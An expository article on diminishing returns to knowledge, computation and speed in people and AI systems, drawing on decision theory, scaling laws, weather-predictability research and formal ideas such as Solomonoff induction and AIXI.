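# Diminishing returns to knowledge, compute and speed in intelligent agents

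## The three inputs and what it means for their returns to fall

An intelligent agent, whether a person or a machine, can get better at a task by knowing more, computing more or thinking faster. Research on diminishing returns to these inputs examines how much each addition improves the agent's results, why the gains usually shrink, and whether improvement ever stops. Economists long ago asked how much more grain an extra labourer could produce from the same field. AI developers now face the same kind of question on a large scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how machine intelligence might develop beyond the human level, estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

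### Knowledge, compute and speed

A chess program's *knowledge* is what it has stored or can look up, such as a table of good opening moves and a formula for judging which side stands better. A programmer can add ten thousand opening lines without changing the processor or the time allowed per move. The program's *thinking time* is the computation it spends on one move. With the same openings and formula, it will usually play better if it examines a hundred million positions instead of one million. Its *speed* is the amount of serial thinking, one step after another, that it does per second of calendar time. If the processor is twice as fast and the number of positions per move stays the same, the program plays the same moves in half the time.

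So speed alone does not improve those moves. It helps when there is a clock, because the owner can then convert speed into thinking time, which is why people easily confuse the two.

A doctor has the same three inputs. She can learn the signs of fifty rare diseases (knowledge), spend an hour on a case instead of ten minutes (compute), or think the same thoughts twice as fast and see the next patient sooner (speed). Speed is limited here in a way it isn't in chess, because a bacterial culture takes a day or more to grow, however quickly the doctor thinks. The culture is a *complement*, an input whose scarcity limits what more of another input can achieve. Genewein and colleagues count real time among the basic limits on any intelligence, because faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments on organisms or economies unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them.

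More total thinking is also different from faster thinking. Ten doctors who each spend an hour on a case do ten hours of thinking in one hour, but none of them reasons faster. If each step of an argument depends on the one before, ten doctors will not finish it sooner than one would.

Machines that learn also need *training compute*, the arithmetic operations that go into building a model before anyone uses it. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, engineers also call thinking time "test-time compute" or "inference compute". Training compute and knowledge overlap, because a good part of training consists of storing what the training text contains. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper sceptical of fears about all-powerful AI, uses this overlap to argue that models have already absorbed most human knowledge, so further training on the same material will probably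 add less and less. This argument does not address how much models would gain from new material or more thinking time.

### The shapes of falling returns

The *marginal return* on an input is the gain in results from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. On a graph with the input along the bottom and the result up the side, it is the slope of the line. A straight rising line means constant returns. Under *diminishing returns*, each unit adds less than the one before, so the line bends towards the horizontal. A line can bend this way without ever going flat.

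*Logarithmic returns* are a case where it never does. Each doubling of the input adds the same amount to the result. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a chess program gains 50 points of playing strength from every doubling of its thinking time. Going from one second to two gains 50 points, and so does going from one hour to two hours. In symbols, with *x* seconds of thinking,

strength = a + 50 · log₂(x),

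where *a* is the strength at one second. The second second brings 50 points and the hundred-and-first brings about 0.7. Yet the curve eventually passes any height one cares to name, at an exponential price: 500 extra points cost 1,024 times the thinking time.

A *ceiling* is the best result any agent could reach on a task, drawn as a horizontal line across the top of the graph. Programmers have found the exact ceiling for chess positions with few pieces left, by having computers check every possible continuation and store the best moves in databases. A contributor to davidmanheim's discussion page on the forum LessWrong describes fifty-move wins from these databases that people cannot really follow and that are provably optimal, so a more intelligent agent could not win any faster.

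When chance affects an outcome, no agent can predict it perfectly. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, for example. The error that remains even when an agent uses all the available information perfectly is called the *irreducible error*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, believe that trained people are already close to it in forecasting elections.

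A *plateau* is the level at which one system stops improving although the task's ceiling is higher. A doctor who reads the same textbook for the tenth time learns next to nothing from it, but a newer book would still teach her something. A plateau and a ceiling can look identical on a graph. The surest way to tell them apart is to find another system that does better, which proves that the first had only reached a plateau. A line can also go flat because of the test used to measure improvement. If a system answers every question correctly on a hundred-question test, it cannot show further improvement on that test.

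The *practical ceiling* is the point beyond which further gains are possible but cost more than they are worth. A curve may reach it long before it flattens. Where the ceiling lies depends on the stakes and on prices. In the invented example, every further 50 points doubles the computing bill, which a team preparing for a world championship might pay but a casual player would not.

Returns can also rise before they fall, which gives an S-shaped curve. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the standard equation for such a curve over time:

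dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

*A* is the system's ability, *k* its initial growth rate and *K* the level at which growth ends. While *A* is small, the second term is negligible and ability grows exponentially. As *A* approaches *K*, the two terms cancel and growth slows to zero. When *A* is a hundredth of *K*, growth is only 1% slower than a pure exponential, so an observer at that stage would have great trouble estimating *K* from the data. Ord allows that the limit might be conceptual or merely practical.

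His graph has time along the bottom, where the earlier ones had an input, and the two kinds of graph can give opposite impressions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware by 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, get 11.25, and round down, though they stress that each factor is uncertain. If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold increase every year gives an equal gain every year, so the graph against time is a straight line. Progress can therefore be steady over time even when returns to compute diminish steeply. If investment slowed, the line would bend even though returns to compute had not changed.

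### The unit of measurement

Whether returns diminish also depends on how the result is measured. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of its tasks, a round of extra training reduces this to 1%, and a second round of the same size reduces it to 0.1%. The first round raises accuracy by 9 percentage points and the second by only 0.9, so returns in accuracy diminish. But each round cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, so returns measured that way are constant.

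Chess players use a scale that behaves in the second way. The *Elo rating*, which bears the name of the physicist Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength on which a given difference in points corresponds to a given expected score. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *D* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should take 76 points from a hundred games. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by ten. A player who already takes 99% of the points from a rival can therefore go on gaining hundreds of rating points while the share of points won hardly moves.

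The table below gives the three error rates in different units. The last column is for a job of a hundred steps, assuming that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole job.

| Error rate | Accuracy | Elo lead with the same expected score | Chance of a faultless hundred-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 382 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 99% | 798 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 90% |

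Read down the columns, the same two improvements show diminishing returns in accuracy, almost constant returns in Elo and increasing returns in finished jobs. None of these units is the wrong one. For a clinic that counts missed diagnoses per thousand patients, the first improvement prevents 90 and the second prevents 9, and the clinic is right to value the first more. Someone who needs long proofs or long computer programs without a mistake should care at least as much about the second. (Real agents can often notice and repair their errors, which softens the last column considerably.)

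Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, relies on such a change of unit in his 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He writes that a model's intelligence grows roughly as the logarithm of the computation and data used to train and run it. He also claims that the economic and social value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". If both claims held, returns to computation and data would fall when measured in intelligence but rise when measured in value, and ever larger investment would make sense. The case for investment depends on the second claim, for which Altman gives no measurement.

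On any scale with a maximum, equal additions of input cannot keep producing equal gains, whatever the agent is like. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as their reference point, is one such scale. It defines intelligence as average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle present, with more weight on the simpler ones, and its maximum is the score of a theoretical optimal agent. The Elo formula sets no maximum, so a flattening Elo curve is more informative than a flattening percentage.

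There may be no single scale for intelligence as a whole. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, called for a definition that would let us compare systems with each other and with people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that machines can be ranked from less to more intelligent, since an AI system is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, a claim about returns needs a named task before anyone can test it.

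The phrase "diminishing returns" also has a second use. Researchers have found that the prediction error of language models falls along a power law as training compute grows, so each doubling of compute removes about the same fraction of the removable error. Returns along this power law already diminish in the textbook sense. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a two-sentence note on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, observes that people who announce diminishing returns in this field mean results worse than the known power laws predict. A headline about diminishing returns may therefore mean that the trend has broken or only that it is continuing.

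### Tasks that need little knowledge and tasks that need much

The value of each input depends heavily on the task. In a *knowledge-light task*, the rules and facts fit in a short statement, and success depends mainly on working out their consequences. Chess is an example, because its rules fill a page or two and everything else about the game follows from them. A *knowledge-heavy task* depends on many separate facts that nobody can derive from one another, such as which medicines interact dangerously. Noahpinion describes an industrial example, the mirrors that the German firm Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would measure a millimetre. Making them takes a vast number of small tricks that aren't in any blueprint and are spread over many employees, each of whom knows a different set.

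Diagnosis is a mixed case because the doctor needs to know many facts about diseases and then reason from the patient's symptoms to the disease that best explains them. More thought helps with the reasoning, but it will not reveal which pills the patient took last week. The same blog quotes the writer Clifford Sosin's more general point that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better, "but it doesn't produce new facts".

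Within limits, knowledge can replace search (working through possible moves or solutions), and search can replace knowledge. A chess program that knows enough to dismiss half of the available moves at every turn has 64 times fewer lines to examine in a search six turns deep. Conversely, a program without an opening book can sometimes find the book's moves by long calculation. AI researchers have used this idea since the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hundreds of if-then rules from human specialists to problems such as choosing an antibiotic. These programs reached useful answers with very little search, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two researchers of that period, later turned the idea into a general principle.

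Genewein and colleagues write that adding computation to brute-force search fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems, and that the breakthroughs have come from heuristics and learned estimates that shrink the space to search. They add that a sufficiently large model can store solutions it has computed once. So in a knowledge-light task, much of an expert's knowledge is saved computation, which an agent could work out again with enough time. In a knowledge-heavy task, the missing fact has to come from an outside source, such as a book or an experiment, and thinking time can at best help the agent decide where to look.

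### The present dispute

Researchers disagree about where people and machines now stand on these curves. François Chollet, in posts of March 2026 that Noahpinion reproduces, calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and places clever people close to that bound, though he grants machines an advantage in speed and memory. Altman writes in *Three Observations* that the logarithmic gains continue, and that it appears one can spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and still get them. He runs a company whose plans depend on that. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind treat the human level as one point on a continuum that extends far beyond it. They think AI is unlikely to plateau there, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, but concede that diminishing returns or hard limits may decide how far machines get. These views differ partly because they count different things.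 Chollet's ratio leaves out speed and memory, Altman's formula is about total resources, and the DeepMind argument relies on large numbers of cooperating systems, so an agent close to Chollet's bound could still gain from every further doubling of its computation. The size and price of those gains on tasks that people care about remain in dispute.

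## What theory says about the value of more knowledge

### The most that knowledge can be worth in one decision

An oil company can drill a well for $3 million, with a 20% chance of striking oil worth $10 million. The well would bring in 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million on average, which is less than the cost of drilling, so a company that cares only about its average profit doesn't drill and earns nothing.

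Now a geologist who is never wrong offers to say whether there is oil. Four times out of five her answer will be no, and the company will do what it would have done anyway. One time in five it will be yes, and the company will drill and clear $7 million. Her advice is therefore worth 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 million on average, and the company should refuse to pay more than that. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out this kind of calculation in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Decision analysts call the result the *expected value of perfect information*:

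EVPI = E[max over a of u(a, s)] − max over a of E[u(a, s)],

where *a* is the action, *s* the true state of the world, *u* the payoff and E an average over the states. In the first term the agent sees the state and then chooses. In the second it has to choose first. No source of knowledge about *s*, however good, can add more than the difference. The company can also work out this ceiling before it has learned anything, so it can turn down a $2 million survey without asking how accurate the survey is.

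The ceiling depends on how sure the agent already is. If the chance of oil were 90%, the company would drill without advice and make 6 million on average. The infallible geologist would raise the average to 6.3 million by preventing the company from drilling dry holes, so perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.3 million.

Howard's calculation covers one decision with a fixed list of options, but a company with fifty such sites could gain up to 70 million from perfect knowledge of the geology. The formula also omits the value of a discovery that makes drilling cheaper, because the discovery adds an action that wasn't on the list. This is a serious gap when applying the formula to research, where much of the value comes from options nobody had thought of.

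### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Real surveys make mistakes. Suppose a survey gives the right answer with probability *q*, whether or not there is oil. A company that drills only after a positive result makes 7 million when the oil is there and the survey finds it, and loses 3 million when the survey is positive and the well is dry. On average this comes to

0.2q × 7 − 0.8(1 − q) × 3 = 3.8q − 2.4 million dollars.

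The sum is negative when *q* is below about 0.63. The company then does better to ignore the survey, so the survey is worth nothing.

| Probability that the survey is right | Chance of oil after a positive result | Value of the survey ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 27% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 37% | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 1.02 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.40 |

The middle column shows why. Drilling pays only if the chance of oil is above 30%, the ratio of the cost to the prize. A positive result from a survey with *q* = 0.6 raises the chance from 20% to 27%, so the company has a better estimate but still won't drill.

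Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). Under certain smoothness conditions, the marginal return on information is zero for an agent that starts with none. If information has any value, the marginal return must therefore rise before it can fall. So when even the first unit of information costs money, it can be best to buy none or a lot rather than a little.

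Both the rise and the fall in the value of extra information appear if the company can repeat the weak survey. Suppose each survey is right 60% of the time and worthless alone, and the surveys' errors are independent. Two surveys are worth $0.12 million together, because two positive results raise the chance of oil to 36%. Ten are worth $0.49 million, fifty are worth $1.13 million, and a hundred are worth $1.32 million, which is close to the ceiling of $1.4 million. The last fifty surveys add less value than the first four.

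The flat stretch at the start doesn't always occur. If the chance of oil were exactly 30%, the company would be undecided, and any survey better than a coin toss would settle its choice. The same 60% survey would then be worth 0.42 million. Radner and Stiglitz's conditions exclude such cases, along with some in which the agent has to estimate a quantity instead of choosing between yes and no. If an engineer's initial uncertainty about a length is as large as the error of one measurement, successive measurements cut the expected squared error from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so returns diminish from the first measurement.

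Facts can also be complements. Someone who knows half the digits of a safe's combination may still have no practical way to open it, and learning the other half is then worth as much as the contents. An agent that valued each half separately would wrongly conclude that neither was worth learning.

### When free information can hurt

It seems obvious that free information can't make a decision worse, and the statistician I. J. Good proved it for an ideal agent in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The proof is short. An agent that receives a piece of evidence *x* can always ignore it and take the action it would have taken anyway. So if it picks the best action for each *x*, its average result is at least as good:

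E over x of [max over a of E(u | x)] ≥ max over a of E(u).

The gain is strictly positive if some possible value of *x* would change the agent's choice for the better. The theorem is about averages, and even an accurate survey will sometimes lead a sensible company to drill a dry hole.

Good's agent knows how reliable its evidence is, revises its probabilities correctly, and then picks the best action. Few real agents always do all three. For example, an overconfident company might drill after every positive result from a free survey with *q* = 0.55, which is better than chance. It would lose an average of about $0.31 million per site (3.8 × 0.55 − 2.4 = −0.31), when not drilling would have cost it nothing.

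Free knowledge can also do harm when learning it changes the situation. Two farmers who each fear hail can agree to share the damage, whoever suffers it. If both see a perfect forecast before they sign, the one whose field is safe will refuse. Both then lose their insurance, which leaves them worse off on average, even though each reasoned perfectly well.

### The error that remains

A survey can in principle settle whether there is oil under a field, but for many questions no available evidence would settle the matter. Suppose that, given everything the instruments have recorded, the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. Meteorologists often score such forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If *p* is the true chance and *f* the forecast,

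expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, here 0.21, and only the second depends on the forecaster. A forecast of 50% has an expected error of 0.25, a forecast of 60% has 0.22, and a forecast of 70% has 0.21. The first ten-point correction therefore reduces the error by 0.03, and the second reduces it by 0.01. Greater intelligence or more thinking time can't reduce the expected error below 0.21.

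More measurement could still help. Suppose data from a new satellite showed that the "70%" days are a mixture of two equally common kinds, one with a 95% chance of rain and one with a 45% chance. The average irreducible error would then drop from 0.21 to about 0.15. Irreducible error therefore always depends on what information is available. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained people are already near this limit in forecasting elections, but that belief applies, at most, to the evidence forecasters now have.

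### Chaos and the price of better measurement

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, even if the system obeys exact laws with no chance in them. Let the error double every two days. After *t* days an initial error *e* has become *e* × 2^(t/2), and the forecast is useless once the error reaches some level *E*. The forecast therefore lasts

T = 2 · log₂(E/e) days.

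If errors double every two days, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by 2 · log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, so the returns to precision are logarithmic. Any horizon can be reached in principle, but extending the forecast by a month requires instruments about 33,000 times as precise.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be worse than this. Weather contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to continental storm systems. Errors in the small motions double faster, then spread to larger ones. An observing network that resolves details half as large gains only the time an error takes to spread from details of that size to ones twice as large, and this time gets shorter as the details get smaller.

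Suppose the top step takes five days, a figure invented for the example. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size shortens the time by a factor of about 0.63. The total is then

5 + 3.2 + 2.0 + 1.3 + 0.8 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The first four halvings give 11.4 days, and the infinitely many that follow add only 2.1 in total. The forecast therefore has a finite limit for any observer whose measurements are even slightly imperfect. If the factor were 1, so that small errors took as long to move up a step as large ones, the series would grow without limit and returns would again be logarithmic. The argument depends on how fast small errors grow and how strongly they affect large ones, both of which researchers have to determine from observation and simulation.

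*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week figure to a different source, a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. The paper adds that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for real weather, as Lorenz later acknowledged. It also reports that in later simulations with fuller physics, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. One of the studies it cites, by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019), found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

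### Machine-learning tests of the weather limit

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times, two per day throughout 2020, they gave GraphCast the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere and compared its forecast with what happened. They then worked out which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast from 2 days to 14.

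With the adjusted starting states, the average error at ten days fell by 86%. The smallest improvement among the 732 cases was 77%. For 61 of the dates, the researchers repeated the procedure over 32 days with more digits of numerical precision, because longer forecasts needed finer adjustments. These forecasts remained skillful for 27.5 days by the usual standard for a useful forecast, and some skill remained detectable until day 33.

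Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the procedure uses the outcome to find the starting state. Vonich and Hakim call their result an existence proof, meaning it shows that some starting states lead to good forecasts. But each state has millions of adjustable numbers, and some of the changes may compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes instead of correcting errors in the measurements. They tested this by giving the same adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design. At four days, the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, Pangu-Weather had kept almost all of the gain, but the larger sample did not confirm this.

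Technical differences can explain some of the smaller gain. For example, Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two snapshots that GraphCast uses, and the adjustments had to be converted to a finer grid. The average adjustment also makes physical sense, since it strengthens the tropical circulation in a way that independent balloon measurements support. But adding it to every starting state reduces the error by just 1–2%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from changes specific to each case, which are the most open to the suspicion that they were fitted to the answer.

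A deeper difficulty is that such networks lack the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared how tiny disturbances grow in physics-based models and in neural networks. In the physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so successive reductions in the initial error improved the forecast less and less, as Lorenz would have expected. In the networks, disturbances of every size grew at the same moderate exponential rate.

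To find the cause, the researchers used a simplified chaotic system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale motion. They trained networks of identical design on different versions of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. Networks trained on the full data did, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the first group.

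The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. Part of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds a small error. An ideal agent of the kind in Good's theorem could never do worse by seeing the fast variables, since it could ignore them. These networks did do worse, which suggests that for a practical learner, the choice of which data to leave out can matter as much as the amount of data.

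Vonich and Hakim instead take the absence of rapid small-scale error growth as a possible sign that small scales affect large ones only weakly, since their forecasts matched the real atmosphere and not just another simulation. If so, the convergent series describes large-scale weather poorly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree that theories of predictability need revisiting, but they think the networks have learned a smoothed system whose errors grow more slowly than those of the real atmosphere. GraphCast hasn't overturned the case for a finite horizon, which still rests mostly on physics-based simulation, but it has made the two-week figure seem less certain.

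### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Weather limits what any forecaster can get from a given set of measurements. In March 2026, Chollet made a similar argument about intelligence in general. He had defined intelligence in his 2019 paper as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. *ARC-AGI Series*, a web page by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, describes it more simply as how quickly one can learn new skills. On this definition, a system converts experience into skill, and no system can get more out of its experience than the experience contains.

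He writes that making a system more intelligent is less like "making the tower taller" than like "making the ball rounder", and that a ball that is already very round can get only a little rounder. He thinks people can get most of the machines' advantages in speed and memory from external tools.

One can accept that an optimum for intelligence exists without accepting that people are near it. Suppose a person learns a new game in ten rounds. If the best possible learner needed eight, perfect intelligence would save two rounds. If the best possible learner needed only one, people would be using ten times as much experience as necessary, and would be far from the optimum that Chollet compares to a perfectly round ball.

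The best-known formal candidate for the optimum is *Solomonoff induction*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It represents experience as a string of zeros and ones and assigns a weight to every computer program whose output begins with that string. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), so each additional bit halves the weight. To predict the next symbol, one compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 1 with the total weight of those that continue with a 0. After 0101010101, for instance, the short program "repeat 01" outweighs any program that lists these ten digits and then does something else.

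Solomonoff proved that this method learns remarkably fast. If some program can compute the true probabilities, and the shortest such program is *K* bits long, then

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K ≈ 0.35 K,

where the error is the gap between the predicted and the true probability, added up over the entire infinite future. For a world whose rules take 1,000 bits, the total can never exceed about 347. Over the first million symbols, the average error per symbol is then at most 0.00035. Since the total is finite, the benefit from further data of the same kind must shrink towards zero. Even the ideal learner has diminishing returns to experience, and any randomness in the world remains on top.

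*K* also separates tasks that require little knowledge from tasks that require a lot. The rules of chess can be written as a short program. A world with a million unrelated yes-or-no facts needs a program of about a million bits, which raises the bound to about 350,000. In such a world, an ideal learner could keep benefiting from new facts for a very long time.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next symbol. The method also depends on the programming language, since a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice of language stops mattering with enough data, but it can determine the prediction when a system learns from only a few examples, which is the ability Chollet wants to measure.

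Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a 2026 essay on a programmer's blog, raises a related objection based on the "no free lunch" theorems. Under these theorems, no learning method does best on every possible class of problems, so an optimum exists only relative to some assumption about which problems are likely. Evolution may have brought humans near the optimum for the problems our ancestors faced and left us far from it on others. Solomonoff's method escapes the theorems only by assuming that simple worlds are likelier than complicated ones. Chollet had already included prior assumptions in his 2019 definition, along with experience and the difficulty of generalising. An optimum can still exist under Towell's objection, but a claim to be "near the optimum" is incomplete unless it specifies the range of problems.

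### Whether intelligence itself has an upper bound

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) extends the question from predicting to acting. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines Solomonoff's way of predicting with a search for the actions that bring the most reward on average. AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter scale. At face value, this upper bound rules out unlimited growth in intelligence.

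Hutter first considers worlds that consist of a single game. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and nobody can be cleverer than a perfect player. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it by complete search is far beyond any feasible computer, so players can keep getting closer to it without reaching it. AIXI is the equivalent of perfect chess play for the world at large. It isn't computable, so every real agent falls short of it.

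He then shows that the bound depends on the choice of scale. If a score *I* can't exceed 1, someone could measure the same agents by 1/(1 − I), which goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, because 0.501 is only slightly better than 0.5. But he also points out that among agents close to the bound, a tiny advantage in score might decide which of them survives or holds power, so a limit on scores doesn't imply a limit on their consequences.

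In Hutter's account, information and computation also limit each other. An agent with instant access to all recorded information could still search only a small part of it in the time it has, so additional knowledge is most useful to an agent with computation to spare. There may also be a limit to what an agent can work out from a small amount of information, though Hutter thinks this is much less clear.

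### How far present agents are from the bound

The AIXI score and the Solomonoff prediction can't be computed, so nobody can measure a person or a machine against them. Hutter considers whether people might already be close to optimal at achieving their goals, partly because behaviour that once looked irrational often makes sense once the right goal is identified. He doubts it but says he can't rule it out. His main reason, which he presents as an extrapolation, is that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good argument that this progression should end with us.

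The objections to Chollet's second claim are about how much people can take in. Towell accepts that human learning from few examples is nearly optimal, but argues that this isn't enough, because people can consider only about seven variables at once. Someone who stores 500 variables in a notebook will still miss a pattern that involves hundreds of them together. His main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, where thousands of parts influence one another. It's a fair example of something people couldn't do with decades of effort and the best external tools, but it's weaker evidence about efficiency. AlphaFold learned from a very large collection of known protein structures, and a system can succeed that way without using its data well.

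In a similar reply, Noah Smith suggests that some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", may be too diffuse for any one person to grasp or pass on, yet orderly enough for a machine to exploit. Groups of people can't overcome this limit, he argues, because each member has to put an idea into words before another can use it. His main example is language, whose rules researchers tried for decades to write down, with little success, before neural networks learned to produce it fluently. But every child learns to speak, and from far less language than these networks use. The example therefore shows that people can't state the rules, but not that they can't learn them. Smith makes clear that his other candidates, including economies, plasmas and turbulence, are guesses.

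Weather may be a better case for him. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that neural networks learn the average effect of small-scale motion on large-scale weather without representing that motion, and nobody has written this effect down as a simple law. The same research also shows that an estimated limit may apply to only one method. Meteorologists, including Lorenz, long doubted that anyone could forecast weather from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The old estimates assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day resembling today and copy what followed. Neural networks now forecast weather from about 40 years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to better learning methods and partly to the smoothing of the data, which removes the fast motions that make forecasting hard.

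The opposite error is just as possible. Ord observes that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume that improvement would stop only at the limit of intelligence, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. He writes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. A proof that a bound exists is also no evidence that anyone will get near it, and Ord writes that growth might end well below the optimum for other reasons.

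## What theory says about more computation and more speed

Solomonoff induction and AIXI assume unlimited computation. Real agents need electricity and time to compute, so they have to decide how much to think about each problem. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the standard answer to 1968, when James Matheson applied Howard's theory of information value to computation and I. J. Good independently proposed a similar rule for chess programs. On this view, a computation, like an oil survey, uses resources and is worth doing only if it leads to a better decision.

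### When another minute of thought pays

Suppose a chess player is about to make a move that she expects to score 0.60 points on average. She rates another move at 0.55, but a further minute of analysis has a 20% chance of showing that it is really worth 0.70. She would then switch and gain 0.10 points. Otherwise she would play the first move anyway. The minute is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 points, less whatever the lost minute will cost her later in the game. If that cost is 0.01 points she should think, and if it is 0.03 she should move. In general,

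net value of a computation = (chance that it changes the decision) × (average gain when it does) − cost.

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, developed this idea for programs that advise doctors. He defined the net value of computation as the increase in the value of the best available action minus the increase in losses from reasoning, chiefly those caused by delay. In an emergency, a rule of thumb can therefore have a higher expected value than a complete analysis that arrives late.

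The stopping rule follows from comparing two options. The agent can act now, with an expected loss *R*, or it can perform some computation *c* first. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, writes the net value of *c* as

R − [λτ + E(V after c)],

where *τ* is the time *c* takes, *λ* is the price of that time, and *V* is the expected total cost from then on if the agent continues in the best way. The agent should stop exactly when no available computation has a positive net value. Before subtracting the cost, the value can't be negative for an ideal agent, for the same reason as in Good's theorem: the agent can ignore the result.

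A computation can also give an agent a lot of information and be worth almost nothing. Suppose two moves are worth 0.600 and 0.601 points, and the player doesn't know which is which. Finding out would resolve a full bit of uncertainty, as much as seeing how a coin landed, but would gain her only 0.0005 points on average. Now suppose her favourite move is worth 0.65 points unless the opponent has a hidden reply that wins at once, which she considers 5% likely. A safe alternative is worth 0.60. Checking for the hidden reply resolves less than a third of a bit, but it is worth 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 points, sixty times as much as in the first case. Tuisov shows that an agent that picks computations by the information they yield can do worse than the best choice by any factor. However, if the possible losses are bounded, a computation that yields very little information can't be worth much.

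### Looking more than one step ahead

The simplest way to apply the stopping rule is to continue only if the next computation, taken alone, would be worth its cost. Hay and colleagues prove that an agent using this one-step rule never continues where the best policy would stop. It often stops too early, though, because changing a decision can take several computations. For example, the agent would never order the first of the weak oil surveys, although ten of them together are valuable. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's definition of the value of computation, restated in *Learning to select computations* (2017), avoids this mistake by counting the improvement from a computation and from the best continuation after it, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

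Hay and colleagues show that if each computation costs *c*, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. If the oil company could run simulations of the field at $10,000 each, it should run no more than 140 on average, since perfect information is worth $1.4 million. The number may be higher in a particular case, because successive results can cancel out and return the agent to its original uncertainty, and it should then continue. Long series of this kind are exponentially unlikely.

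The same paper works out a case in which the value of each step falls at a known rate. An agent has to choose between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. It can simulate the unknown option as often as it likes. After *n* simulations, one more can by itself raise the expected success rate of the agent's choice by at most 0.25/(n + 3), because each new result shifts the average less as results accumulate. This limit is 0.083 for the first simulation and 0.0024 for the 101st. If running a simulation is as undesirable as a 0.001 drop in the expected success rate, the agent should never run more than 247.

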